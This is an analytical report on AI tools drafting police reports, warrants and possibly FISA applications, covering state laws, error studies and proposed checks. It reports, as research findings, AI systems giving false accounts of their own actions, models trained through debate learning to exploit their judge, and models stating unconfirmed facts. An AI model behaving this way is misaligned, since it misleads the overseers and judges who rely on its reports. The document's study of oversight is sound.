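An agent preparing a FISA application must pick out the relevant facts from a case file, and other agencies now use AI for that kind of work. So far, no public evidence shows that the FBI or the Justice Department drafts these applications with AI. The closest evidence comes from police departments, which use AI to write incident reports and search case files. Some can now buy software that drafts warrants.

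### What the government has disclosed

The Justice Department listed 315 uses of AI for 2025, 31 percent more than the year before. It marked 114 of them "high-impact", meaning they can significantly affect people's rights or safety. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* describes tools on the list that forecast prisoners' behavior, recognize faces and help with lawsuits, but none that drafts surveillance applications.

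Two entries come fairly close. The department's Civil Division is exploring software that synthesizes records and summarizes depositions. The office that supports federal prosecutors around the country has used a generative AI tool since June 2025 for "integration and analysis of case information". If an agent built a FISA application on a summary from a general tool like these, the application would be AI-prepared, but the list would not show that.

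The FBI's part of the list, posted in January 2026, had 50 entries. In August the bureau's chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, said it had approved 139 uses, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). She did not describe the new ones, and a spokesperson said they would appear in the next annual list. The FBI had disclosed nine high-impact uses as already in operation but had not completed the required risk management for any of them, and the department missed the April deadline.

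The absence of FISA from these lists is weak evidence that AI isn't used in FISA work. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the department calls its 2025 list incomplete because it withheld some information. A tool that handles FISA material would be an obvious thing to withhold. An audit by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found the FBI "in the early stages" of adopting AI as an intelligence agency, which makes heavy use in FISA work less likely at the time. But the number of AI uses the bureau listed more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, so that finding may be out of date.

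### From body camera to signed report

The best-documented drafting tool is Draft One, from Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated the tool in 2025 using police records and Axon's manuals. Techdirt's *draft one* reprints the findings.

Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and a variant of ChatGPT writes a narrative using only the transcript, not the video. The draft has bracketed gaps where the officer can add what they saw, but the officer can also delete the brackets. After correcting the text, the officer signs a statement that Draft One generated the report and that they have reviewed it and made the edits needed to match their recollection. The officer then pastes the text into the department's records system, and the AI's draft disappears when they close the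 window.

An Axon product manager said the software does not save its AI drafts "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon executive argued that an officer using a word processor would not have to save every draft either. EFF replied that word-processor drafts all come from one author, whereas the AI's draft is a second party's account. EFF's argument is stronger, because if a finished report contains a false statement, only the AI's draft could show whether the software or the officer introduced it.

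The software's logs show whether an officer requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer changed. It can also be hard to find which reports were drafted with the tool. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires a disclosure line in each one, so it could search for "draft one", and it found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they could not produce such a list. Axon keeps its own record of which reports used the tool. It also told one Colorado department that a bug had let officers get around the controls against submitting a draft unread at least three times.

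In January 2026, police in Heber City, Utah, explained why an AI-drafted report said an officer had turned into a frog. The Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background, and the software treated its dialogue as part of the incident. The city was testing two products, and a local television station identified this one as Draft One. An error this absurd does little harm, because any reader will notice it.

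Missing facts are harder to spot. The police chief in Evanston, Wyoming, pointed out that a camera cannot smell gunpowder or the alcohol on a driver's breath, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), a commentator's blog post. A Draft One narrative omits anything nobody said aloud unless the officer remembers to add it, and the draft already seems finished when the officer reads it.

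### Warrants and case files

A tool that drafts warrant affidavits has to select facts from a whole investigation, whereas a police report describes one event. Code Four, a company founded in 2025, sells a product called INSIGHTS that combines case files, phone data, call logs and camera footage so that detectives can ask questions about them. SmarterArticles reports that INSIGHTS can also draft warrants and affidavits, but its source appears to be a sponsored article by one of Code Four's founders. About 165 agencies use Code Four's software, but it is unclear how many use it for warrants, or whether the judges who approved any such warrants knew it had been used.

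Longeye searches police case files but does not write reports. *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner*, a Washington Post story reprinted in The Indiana Lawyer, describes how police upload the material for one case and the software uses only that material to build timelines, translate calls and find key moments in recordings. The software links every finding to its source and logs its use. The company says that 35 agencies have run 25 million files through it in 2026.

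Lauren Cunningham, an Oklahoma City detective, used to spend about 20 hours a week listening to murder suspects' jail calls, and with Longeye she now spends less than five. Another investigator had ten calls translated and found a confession in a child rape case. These are real gains, but courts have not yet decided most cases involving Longeye.

The source links serve the same purpose as a Woods File, because a reviewer can open the recording and check that the suspect said what the software reported. They do not help with the calls that the software passed over, so an innocent explanation in one of those calls might never be heard by a reviewer.

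The same search could also find evidence for the defense, and Longeye offers public defenders a discount. Marc Caudel, a defense investigator who is testing it, thinks AI could make the defense and prosecution more equal. But in a FISA case only the government has the file, so only the government can search it for facts that help the target.

Cunningham's city requires officers to disclose when they use generative AI to write a report. She thought Longeye would count as "work product" and probably need no disclosure. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association said that existing state laws may not cover it either, because it does not write patrol reports. The current rules therefore apply mainly to tools that write the final text, although a tool that picks the facts can do more to mislead a judge.

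### A sentence and some photographs

In November 2025 Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, issued a 223-page opinion on how immigration agents had used force during a crackdown there and the protests that followed. A two-sentence footnote in the opinion concerned AI. Lauer (2025), in *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports,’* reports that Ellis saw at least one body-camera video in which an agent gave ChatGPT a brief, one-sentence description and several images and asked it to compile a narrative for a use-of-force report.

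Ellis had found discrepancies between the agents' official accounts and the footage. She wrote that using ChatGPT this way undermined the agents' credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports". She did not find that it had caused any particular error, and she did not specify in the footnote how many of the reports involved AI.

Whether force was justified depends heavily on what the officer perceived at that moment, but one sentence and a few pictures contain very little of that. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, told Lauer that giving ChatGPT so little information was close to "begging it to make up facts".

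The footage revealed both the discrepancies and the use of ChatGPT during a lawsuit, where the opposing side had good reason to look for them. A FISA application has no opposing party, and nobody films the agent writing it.

### Invented citations

Generative AI sometimes invents court decisions, and lawyers acting for governments have cited them in filings. In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, reprimanded three private lawyers whom the state was paying to defend its former prison commissioner, and removed them from the case. One of them had used ChatGPT to add citations to two filings and had not checked the citations. Lawyers for the prisoner suing the former commissioner had pointed out that the cited decisions did not exist.

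Invented citations are among the easiest AI errors to catch, because case law is public and a clerk can look up each decision in minutes. A false statement about what an informant said is harder to catch, because the judge does not have the file that would disprove it.

Denning's *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts* describes the different ways courts have responded to AI-written filings. Some prohibit them. One Texas court requires filers to certify that a licensed lawyer has checked everything the AI contributed against traditional legal sources. Under the Illinois Supreme Court's policy, courts should not require lawyers to disclose AI use, because lawyers are accountable for whatever they file.

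An order in Cabarrus County, North Carolina, requires lawyers to disclose, generally 90 days before trial, if they used AI to generate or alter evidence, but not if it helped write their arguments. That distinction would suit surveillance applications, because a judge can test the legal argument independently but has to rely on the applicant for the facts. The 90-day deadline would not work, since there is usually no trial.

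### What the state laws require

California and Utah have passed laws on AI-written police reports. The table compares the two laws, using Public.law's text of California's *Penal Code section 13663* and the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | May 2025 |
| Disclosure | The report names each AI program used and includes a set sentence stating that AI wrote it "either fully or in part" | The report includes a disclaimer that it contains AI-generated content |
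| Signature | The officer verifies that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct | The author certifies that they read and reviewed it for accuracy |
| First draft | The agency keeps it as long as the final report | No requirement |
| Audit trail | The agency records who used the AI and any footage that went into the report | No requirement |
| What it covers | Narratives drafted from camera recordings or an officer's dictation | Police reports and other law enforcement records |

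California's rule on drafts is the stronger protection. EFF points out that it lets judges, defense lawyers and auditors see which parts the officer wrote and which the software wrote. Draft One, as EFF described it in 2025, could not have complied because it kept no drafts.

The law only requires an agency to keep the first draft, so if an officer runs the software several times and works from the fourth version, the saved draft could bear little relation to the final report. A draft also doesn't legally count as the officer's statement, which should make it harder for a defense lawyer to argue that a change between the draft and the report shows the officer changing their story.

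The law's scope is a larger problem. Its definition of AI applies to systems that work from camera recordings or dictation, so it probably doesn't cover software that drafts an affidavit from a case file. The law also doesn't cover federal agencies. The agent in Ellis's footnote would not have broken the disclosure rule or the drafts rule if the incident had happened in Los Angeles. Utah's law might cover warrant affidavits under the phrase "other law enforcement record," but it requires only a disclaimer and a certification.

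In 2026 Utah's senators voted 28 to 0 for a bill that would also have made police agencies publish their AI policies, but FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) records that it did not become law. CNA's *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (2026), from a research organization that advises police, describes Texas as focusing on transparency and banning some uses of AI, and Colorado as focusing on discrimination by high-risk systems. In August at least three Wyoming police departments were testing AI, and the state had no law requiring disclosure or the keeping of drafts.

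### Prosecutors and judges

Some prosecutors have acted without waiting for legislation. In King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, the prosecutor's office bars police from using AI-generated reports because they might contain damaging errors. The prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, urged caution in September 2026 as more of the state's police departments adopted the tools, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026). Two months later, prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police about disclosing AI use in their narratives, according to Grigg's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (2026).

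A ban like King County's is simple, but prosecutors have to rely on officers to say when they used AI, and the ban gives those officers a reason not to say so.

Judges who approve warrants have guidance on AI evidence but no rule. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which supports state court systems, publishes a bench card, a short reference sheet, for judges who review warrant applications, especially in emergencies or after hearing only one side. NCSC's *Assessing digital & AI evidence in warrant applications* describes the card as help in judging the reliability, sufficiency and source of information, and gives facial recognition as an example of the tools that complicate this. NCSC's *AI-generated evidence* introduces related cards with questions about the source of AI evidence, who has handled it and how it was verified.

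These are sensible questions for a judge to ask when an affidavit mentions AI, but otherwise the judge has no reason to ask them. In Utah the median warrant review took about three minutes, which leaves little time for a checklist. If a judge asks how someone verified a summary, the answer comes from the applicant.

### The case for the tools

The main argument for AI drafting is that it saves time. Axon says that Draft One halves report-writing time, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026), and a Heber City sergeant said AI saved him six to eight hours a week. Such testimony is weak evidence, because in Manchester, New Hampshire, most officers thought Draft One was faster, but the time stamps on their reports showed no improvement. Manchester dropped the tool in 2024, and so did Anchorage, Alaska, which also found that it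 saved no time. AI has improved a lot since then, so these results may not hold for current versions.

Another argument is that AI can produce fuller records, and this one matters more for surveillance. An FBI agent searched a long record for Carter Page's "October surprise" remark and missed his denial about Manafort in the same document. Software can read every page each time, and it would probably have found the denial if someone had asked for everything in Page's favor, but the agent was looking only for the remark.

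AI might also prevent clerical errors. Many of the errors in the audited FBI applications were wrong dates or typos, and software that copies details straight from documents should make fewer of those. Early experience is mixed. Lafayette's officers spent seven months testing Form One, another Axon product, which fills in routine fields such as names and addresses. It got names and license plates wrong even when they were clear in the footage, and one officer said a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had "early access" to the product.

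### Ferguson's case against

Law professor Ferguson (2025) makes the fullest legal argument against the tools in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*. Ferguson starts with the importance of police reports, which are often the only official account of an incident and affect decisions on charges, probable cause, pretrial detention and plea bargains. In minor cases, where police investigate little further, the report may decide the outcome.

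Ferguson is concerned about errors and bias in transcription, how developers trained the models, and how the software's prompts influence the final report. He also warns that AI will fill gaps, both factual and legal. If an officer stops a driver for no clear reason, a model trained on thousands of reports might supply one that officers usually give. The report would then contain, as Ferguson told Lauer, "what the model thinks should have happened", and the officer, reading it later, might sincerely remember the stop that way.

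Probable cause depends on the officer having had real reasons for suspicion. If software supplies the reasons, the judge is reviewing a plausible story rather than the officer's own reasons. Ferguson calls this "generative suspicion". He also distinguishes between a narrow view of a police report, as a tool for processing a case, and a broader view, as a way of holding police accountable. Saving time is a strong argument for AI drafting on the narrow view but a much weaker one on the broader view.

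The gap-filling argument applies to FISA applications too, and perhaps more strongly. An AI system that has seen many successful applications would learn what a convincing one looks like, including how a typical spy behaves. If the file contained little evidence, the system could follow that pattern and write a more convincing application than the facts support. People do this too, as the FBI did with its borrowed sentence about Steele's record. Ferguson's argument shows that AI could make such errors easier to make, but not that it makes them more common.

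Stanley (2026), of the American Civil Liberties Union, points out in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* that companies selling AI report software also sell police other equipment. They could train the software to leave that equipment out of reports or describe it favorably. This is an argument about incentives, not an observed practice. An officer who was not told the software had been trained this way could sign the report in good faith, and so could every later approver.

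### Counting the errors

These incidents don't show how often AI-written reports are wrong. People notice and report errors that are absurd, such as the frog, or that a lawsuit happens to expose. A plausible error, such as writing that a suspect reached into his waistband when he only reached toward it, would probably go unnoticed. AI errors also attract reporters, while mistakes in an ordinary officer's report rarely make the news, so a collection of incidents could make AI look worse than the officers it is helping.

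The number of reports is also missing, and Axon may be the only party that knows how many Draft One reports exist. Palm Beach County's 3,000 in about four months suggests that the national total is large. If so, the handful of known failures could be consistent with a very low error rate. The rate could also be high, because where drafts were not kept, nobody can count the errors that officers corrected or let through.

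To measure the error rate, someone would have to take a random sample of reports, some written with AI and some without, and check each against the recording of the incident. Police could do this with footage they already hold. A FISA application usually has no single recording behind it, so the reviewer would have to read the case file.

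## Experiments on AI writers, omissions and checkers

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on AI-written warrant affidavits. The closest is by Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, who had a ChatGPT model write more than 140,000 legal memos from real police reports on common minor offenses, to study how AI might influence prosecutors. Their experiment starts with a finished report, but surveillance applications have mostly gone wrong earlier, when someone chose which facts to include. The evidence on that step comes from other kinds of documents, mainly police reports and doctors' notes.

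### Police reports with and without AI

In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) found no time savings from Axon's Draft One in a trial in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to the tool and 43 to their usual method, and measured how long each of 755 reports took from opening to submission. Axon had publicized an officer's claim that colleagues testing the tool spent 82 percent less time on reports.

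Officers with the tool took about 30 minutes less per report on average, but the standard error was 40 minutes, so the main result was largely inconclusive. Most of that uncertainty came from 23 reports that took four hours or longer. Among the shorter reports, those written with the tool took about 2 minutes longer, with a margin of error from about 6 minutes faster to 10 minutes slower. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a saving of 10 minutes, but a saving that large is very unlikely for these shorter reports. One possible reason is that officers, besides writing the narrative, also enter details of each person and piece of property into separate fields.

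The trial measured only speed. To test quality, Adams et al. gave 80 of its reports to 92 supervisors, who had approved police reports for an average of nearly 22 years. Officers had used Draft One for 20 of the 80, according to the ACLU. The supervisors did not know which ones, and they guessed no better than chance.

Overall ratings showed no clear difference between the AI-assisted reports and the others, but raters scored the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. They also rated these reports less complete, as one would expect from software that works only from a transcript. But they approved both kinds equally often, about 22 percent of the time.

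The accuracy result is fragile. Accuracy was one of six ratings, and if the six were independent, at least one result this strong (p = 0.038) would turn up by chance about one time in five. All six estimates went against the AI-assisted reports, but that is weaker evidence than it seems because one person's ratings of the same report tend to rise and fall together. The supervisors also rated how accurate a report seemed rather than counting its errors against the footage.

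For surveillance, police managers' approval rates matter more than their ratings, because a supervisor who senses that a report is less accurate but still signs it has not protected anyone. The ACLU concludes that fluent AI writing does not fool experienced police managers. Their ratings fit that conclusion, but their approvals do not. However, the experiment included only 20 AI-assisted reports, so it could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points in approval.

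British police have tested AI software that writes witness statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* found that the software's statements were harder to read than the average officer's, and that some from the first phase contained invented content. The developers are working on a second version.

### Guessing and unsupported statements

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks each model 6,000 hard factual questions and lets it decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it did not answer correctly. In October and November 2026 the rates ranged from 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50 percent.

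A high rate can belong to a very knowledgeable model. The firm's overall score counts correct answers minus wrong ones, so it is possible to work out roughly what two of these models did with all the questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

Opus answered more questions correctly than Carbon but gave more than three times as many false answers. Someone who can check every answer might prefer Opus, but a judge who can't is better off with Carbon.

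Models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they were right barely more often than wrong.

Published rates also depend heavily on who measures them and how, so a rate means little without a description of the test. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2 percent. Within about three hours, OpenAI had changed that figure to 2 percent and the previous model's from 12.2 to 9.4 percent, as Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of the page. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate. These figures don't contradict the 59 percent, because they come from a different test and an earlier version of the model.

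A model can also recognize that information is missing and answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that leading models do well on solvable questions but often answer questions that lack a necessary fact. After the researchers trained two open models, both became better at noticing the gap and at declining to answer, but they still noticed more often than they declined. An AI system drafting an application could therefore recognize that nobody had confirmed a date and still state it as fact.

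These tests mostly measure a model's recall and reasoning. Drafting is different because the model is given the source, as when hospital software turns a recorded consultation into a note for the doctor to sign. *One note in three* (2026) describes a check of 565 notes that three commercial products wrote from the same 142 consultations. The researchers verified at least one failure in 31.3 percent of the notes, or 24.8 percent if they excluded invented identity details and dates, which a patient's record would normally supply. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication.

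Two of the three products recorded a physical examination after a telephone call. They had apparently presented what the patient said as something the doctor had observed, which makes it look like much stronger evidence. The equivalent in a surveillance application would be reporting an informant's claim as something an agent saw.

Human notes are a weak benchmark too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. More than half of the discrepancies in the larger set were missing facts. Some turned a tentative remark, such as "i think you've got a little contusion", into a definite diagnosis. The totals probably overstate the harm, because AI models did much of the checking and a good note can leave things out. Even so, they make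 it hard to argue that AI introduced these faults.

AI systems have sometimes given false accounts of their own actions, so a system's claim that it read every document in a file is poor evidence that it did.

### Noticing what is missing

In 2025, AI models were much worse at finding omissions than at finding false statements. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by giving them an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asking which lines were missing. The 4,302 documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The score, out of 100, combines the share of missing lines that a model named with the share of its named lines that were really missing.

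The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2, and no model scored above 40 on code. The three models tested on poems with stray lines inserted scored about 99.5, but they scored between about 30 and 74 when lines were removed instead.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the models overlook missing lines because they work by relating pieces of text to one another, and a gap provides no text to relate to. Putting a marker wherever a line was missing raised scores by 35.7 percent on average, which fits that explanation. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. This is discouraging for surveillance work, because a single missing fact in a long application may be the one that matters.

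Newer scores are much higher on two of the three tasks. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for repeating such tests, reports a new run in which a Claude model scored 98.6 on poetry and 100 on numbers, but only 23 to 45 on code. The official AbsenceBench leaderboard, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still has 2025 models at the top, so it has no scores for the leading models of late 2026.

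This task may not matter much longer, because ordinary software can compare two versions of a document line by line without missing anything. A surveillance application can't be checked this way because it is a new document based on a case file. A checker has to understand the file, decide which facts matter and notice if the application leaves any of them out.

Fox and colleagues built pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one error. In 293 pairs they removed a fact, and in 202 they added or altered one. An AI checker then scored each note against the transcript of the consultation. A checker that could not tell the two notes apart would give the flawed one the lower score half the time.

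Across eight versions, the checker gave the flawed note the lower score in 79 to 94 percent of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50 to 63 percent of pairs with a missing fact. It did worse when it had to say whether a single note was flawed, as it would in practice. One of the better versions flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5 percent of the sound ones. Rewording the instructions or asking the checker eight times did not make it usable. A checker from the researchers' own production system did no better, scoring the flawed note lower in 51.8 percent of pairs with a missing fact.

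The AI detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the sound ones. Another caught 36.9 percent and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent. Both were large improvements, but they still missed most of the notes with omissions.

These figures probably understate what AI can do. The eight checkers ran on low-cost settings without extended reasoning, as commercial systems often do. One of the eight designs, when run on a Gemini model, caught about 20 percent of the flawed notes with few false alarms and without a list of facts. That model also reasoned before answering, so it is unclear whether the model or the reasoning made the difference.

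*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found the same weakness in a simpler task. AI reviewers checked 240 answer lists after the researchers had added two wrong entries or removed two correct ones. They caught 71 to 86 percent of the added entries but only 10 to 15 percent of the removed ones. Stronger reviewers with more information narrowed the difference but did not reverse it.

Both of Fox and colleagues' list-based methods failed when a version of the missing fact remained elsewhere in the note. They would probably have failed in the same way on the first Carter Page application, which mentioned his public denials but not his private ones. A checker looking for "Page denied the allegations" would have found that in the application and not flagged the omission.

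### People reviewing AI text

People do not seem to share the machines' particular trouble with omissions, but they are not good at finding errors either. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the false statements. If approvers do no better, each would miss most errors of both kinds. A second approver would help less than if the two missed errors independently, because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

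Lawyers face a similar problem. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that nothing in an AI-written draft points to what it leaves out, so the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was supposed to save. On this view, a lawyer cannot meet their duty by reading the draft, however carefully. The argument is convincing if the lawyer checks only the draft. But software can redo part of the work by listing the facts in a source without seeing the draft, and a person then has to examine only the differences between that list and the draft.

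When a statement comes from a witness interview, there may be no source to check it against. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026), an analysis of the risks of police AI, notes that spotting an omission depends partly on what the interviewer and the witness remember. It also suggests that using an automated tool might make people more alert to omissions.

Axon has tried to keep officers alert. According to Adams and colleagues, the company says Draft One can insert deliberate errors into a draft for the officer to correct. Neither of the Manchester experiments measured whether this makes officers read more carefully. An officer might also learn to find the planted errors, which could be easy to spot, and stop looking for others.

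### One adviser or two

An approver who can't check the facts might do better after hearing from both sides. AI researchers have tested this because they expect that people will one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In "consultancy", one AI model argues for an assigned answer, and the judge can question it. In "debate", two models argue for opposite answers, and the judge chooses between them.

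According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy, which uses a single adviser, when the advisers could read a text hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues showed in 2024 that debates between stronger models also helped weaker AI judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. Michael and colleagues' experiment is directly relevant to omissions because many of the errors people made with a single adviser arose from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

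Debate helped less when the judge had the same information as the advisers. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently beat letting an AI judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate's gains over consultancy were smaller in the 2024 work on mathematics, coding and logic than in the hidden-text experiments.

Two newer experiments used human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI advisers. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known science and technology, and repeated the test with AI judges. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments before and after the advice.

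| Judges | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims | 61.4 → 60.0 | 63.2 → 70.1 |
| People, science claims | 51.3 → 48.8 | 41.3 → 57.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science claims | 84.4 → 76.6 | 85.3 → 79.0 |
| GPT-5.2, science claims | Not tested | 84.8 → 90.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, science claims | Not tested | 72.3 → 47.5 |

In both experiments people improved after a debate but not after hearing one adviser. The COVID-19 result is firmer. In the science experiment, the debate group started well below the 50 percent that guessing would produce, so it had more room to improve. The two groups ended about nine points apart, which could easily be chance because, judging from the percentages, they had only about 92 and 80 people.

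The AI judges did not all benefit from advisers. Claude Sonnet 4 already knew most of the answers, and hearing from one or two advisers made it less accurate. Debate helped GPT-5.2 but pushed Gemma's accuracy below chance. If an agency used AI to judge between opposing AI advisers, the result could depend more on the choice of judge than on the debate. Carro and colleagues also describe research in which training models through debate improved their mathematics but taught them to exploit the judge.

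Using more AI judges did not reliably help. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate after hearing it. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer about twice as often as a wrong one (16.5 against 8.6 percent). When the panel mixed models from different companies, judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than right ones (27.8 against 11.1 percent). An agency that ran several copies of one AI checker might therefore get little more protection than it would from one.

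There is also a dispute about whether consultancy is a fair comparison. The researchers give the single adviser the wrong answer half the time, but a real adviser is usually right more often. *Confirmation bias* (2025) discusses a variant in which the adviser chooses its own side, which is closer to the position of an FBI agent, who normally believes that the target is a spy. A judge who agrees with a mostly correct adviser will be right most of the time, but will provide no protection in the cases where the adviser is wrong, which are the reason for having a judge. *Confirmation bias* also reports an earlier finding that judges agreed more with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. Better AI drafting could have the same effect if the facts behind the application did not improve too.

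In the hidden-text experiments, both advisers could read the text, so either could point out what the other omitted. An outside lawyer at the surveillance court usually has only the government's papers, like a debater who has read only the opponent's summary of the text. None of the debate experiments tested that arrangement, and the benefit of a second adviser might largely disappear under it.

### From test data to a classified file

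Fox and colleagues knew which facts were missing from their notes because they had removed them. Nobody has a list of the facts missing from a surveillance application, and people disagree about what belongs on one. When the researchers asked two AI models to grade the importance of medical details, the models agreed barely more often than chance. Agreement was much better under written grading rules, although that comparison used different models and details. Without a court definition of a material fact, two honest reviewers of the same file could produce quite different lists of omissions.

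The medical test was also smaller in scale. Each consultation contained about 25 to 33 core facts, all in one transcript. An FBI case file may contain thousands of documents that contradict one another, some of them from informants who are lying. The missing fact may also be outside the case file, as with the FIFA file in the Page case.

The missing facts in these tests were also a mix of important and trivial ones, and the rest of each note stayed the same. The facts missing from the Page applications all weakened the agents' case. A checker might more easily recognize a fact as important if it contradicts the rest of the document. But an AI checker that reads the application might also adopt the agents' view and dismiss the fact for the same reasons they did. An experiment could test this by removing only facts that hurt the writer's case, but none of these did.

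## Ways to check an AI-prepared application

An AI-prepared application can go wrong in the same ways as one an agent writes by hand, and each kind of error has to be checked against a different source. Reviewers can find a misstatement by comparing the sentence with the document it is based on. To find an omission they need the rest of the case file, and to find a misdescription of a system they need to examine the system itself. No single check covers all three, so the table compares seven checks. Most have a precedent, but nobody appears to have published a trial of any of them on surveillance applications written with AI.

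| Check | Catches | Misses | Effect of AI drafting on its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A source link for every sentence, tested by a program the applicant does not control | Misstatements | Omissions, and mistakes already in the source | Much cheaper |
| 2. A frozen copy of the case file, searched for contrary facts | Omissions, if the fact is in the file | Facts outside the file or never written down | Cheaper to search, but people must read what the search flags |
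| 3. Retained prompts, drafts and logs, with disclosure of what AI did | Few errors alone, but it shows how an error got in | Errors nobody investigates | Cheap, because software can keep the record |
| 4. An amicus with access to the file | Omissions and one-sided readings of the facts | Facts outside the file | Cheaper, if the amicus has search tools |
| 5. Hands-on tests of any system the application describes | System misdescriptions | Tools that no filing mentions | Dearer, because the AI is one more system to test |
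| 6. Random audits with consequences | Whatever the auditors look for, after the event | Most individual flawed applications | Cheaper per audit |
| 7. A named person who swears to the facts | Errors that person notices | Errors hidden from that person | Dearer, if the oath is to mean anything |

### A source for every sentence

FBI agents must already keep a document supporting every factual statement in an application. An electronic version of this file would link each sentence to the exact passage that supports it. A program run by the court's staff or the Justice Department's lawyers, rather than the FBI, would open every link, compare the passage with the sentence, and hold the application back if they didn't match.

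Ordinary code can reliably confirm that a document exists, that nobody has edited it since the drafter cited it, and that dates, names and quotations match the source. When the Justice Department rechecked 29 applications, it found 205 errors that it called non-material. Of these, 80 were wrong dates or typographical errors, most of which simple code would probably have flagged. The 93 departures from a source document are harder to check, because a person or a language model has to judge whether a sentence fairly describes an interview record.

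AI drafting makes this check much easier. An agent who writes from memory has to go back and find a document for each statement, but software that drafts from documents can record the source passage as it writes. The check is also easy to repeat, which eases an old dispute over documenting repeated facts. Adam Klein, who chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, read nineteen complete FBI terrorism applications and published his personal conclusions in *Chairman's White Paper* (2021). He wanted to free specialist lawyers from repetitive tasks that did little for privacy, and one of his proposals was that a Woods File need not document repeated facts again. emptywheel's *PCLOB the Essential Oversight Link Designed to Be Inadequate* (2021) objects that this would undercut some of the findings on Carter Page. Both have a point when people do the work, because lawyers' time is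 scarce but all seven errors in the first Page application reappeared in the renewals. A program could retest every link between a statement and its source at every renewal in minutes.

A link shows only that a sentence matches its source. If the source is a summary that contains a mistake, a sentence that repeats the mistake still passes the check. A link from an English sentence to a machine translation could likewise confirm a mistranslation. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, has described AI models that translate with 80 percent accuracy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI*. The links therefore have to lead to the earliest record, such as the recording or the interview notes.

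Judges might also take a page of successful links as proof that an application is true, when the links show only that the government has repeated its sources correctly. The program could therefore report "matches its source" instead of "verified". Klein noted that applications mix facts with the FBI's judgments about what the facts mean. A judgment has no source to link to, but the drafter could mark each one and link it to the facts it rests on.

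### Searching a frozen copy of the file

Finding what an application omits requires searching the information the agency held. On the day the government submits its draft, the FBI would copy the case file, and nobody would be allowed to alter the copy. The court would keep a short code computed from the copy's contents, and changing even one character of the copy would produce a different code. A reviewer who answers to the approver would then search the copy for facts in the target's favor, using a different AI model from the one that helped draft the application.

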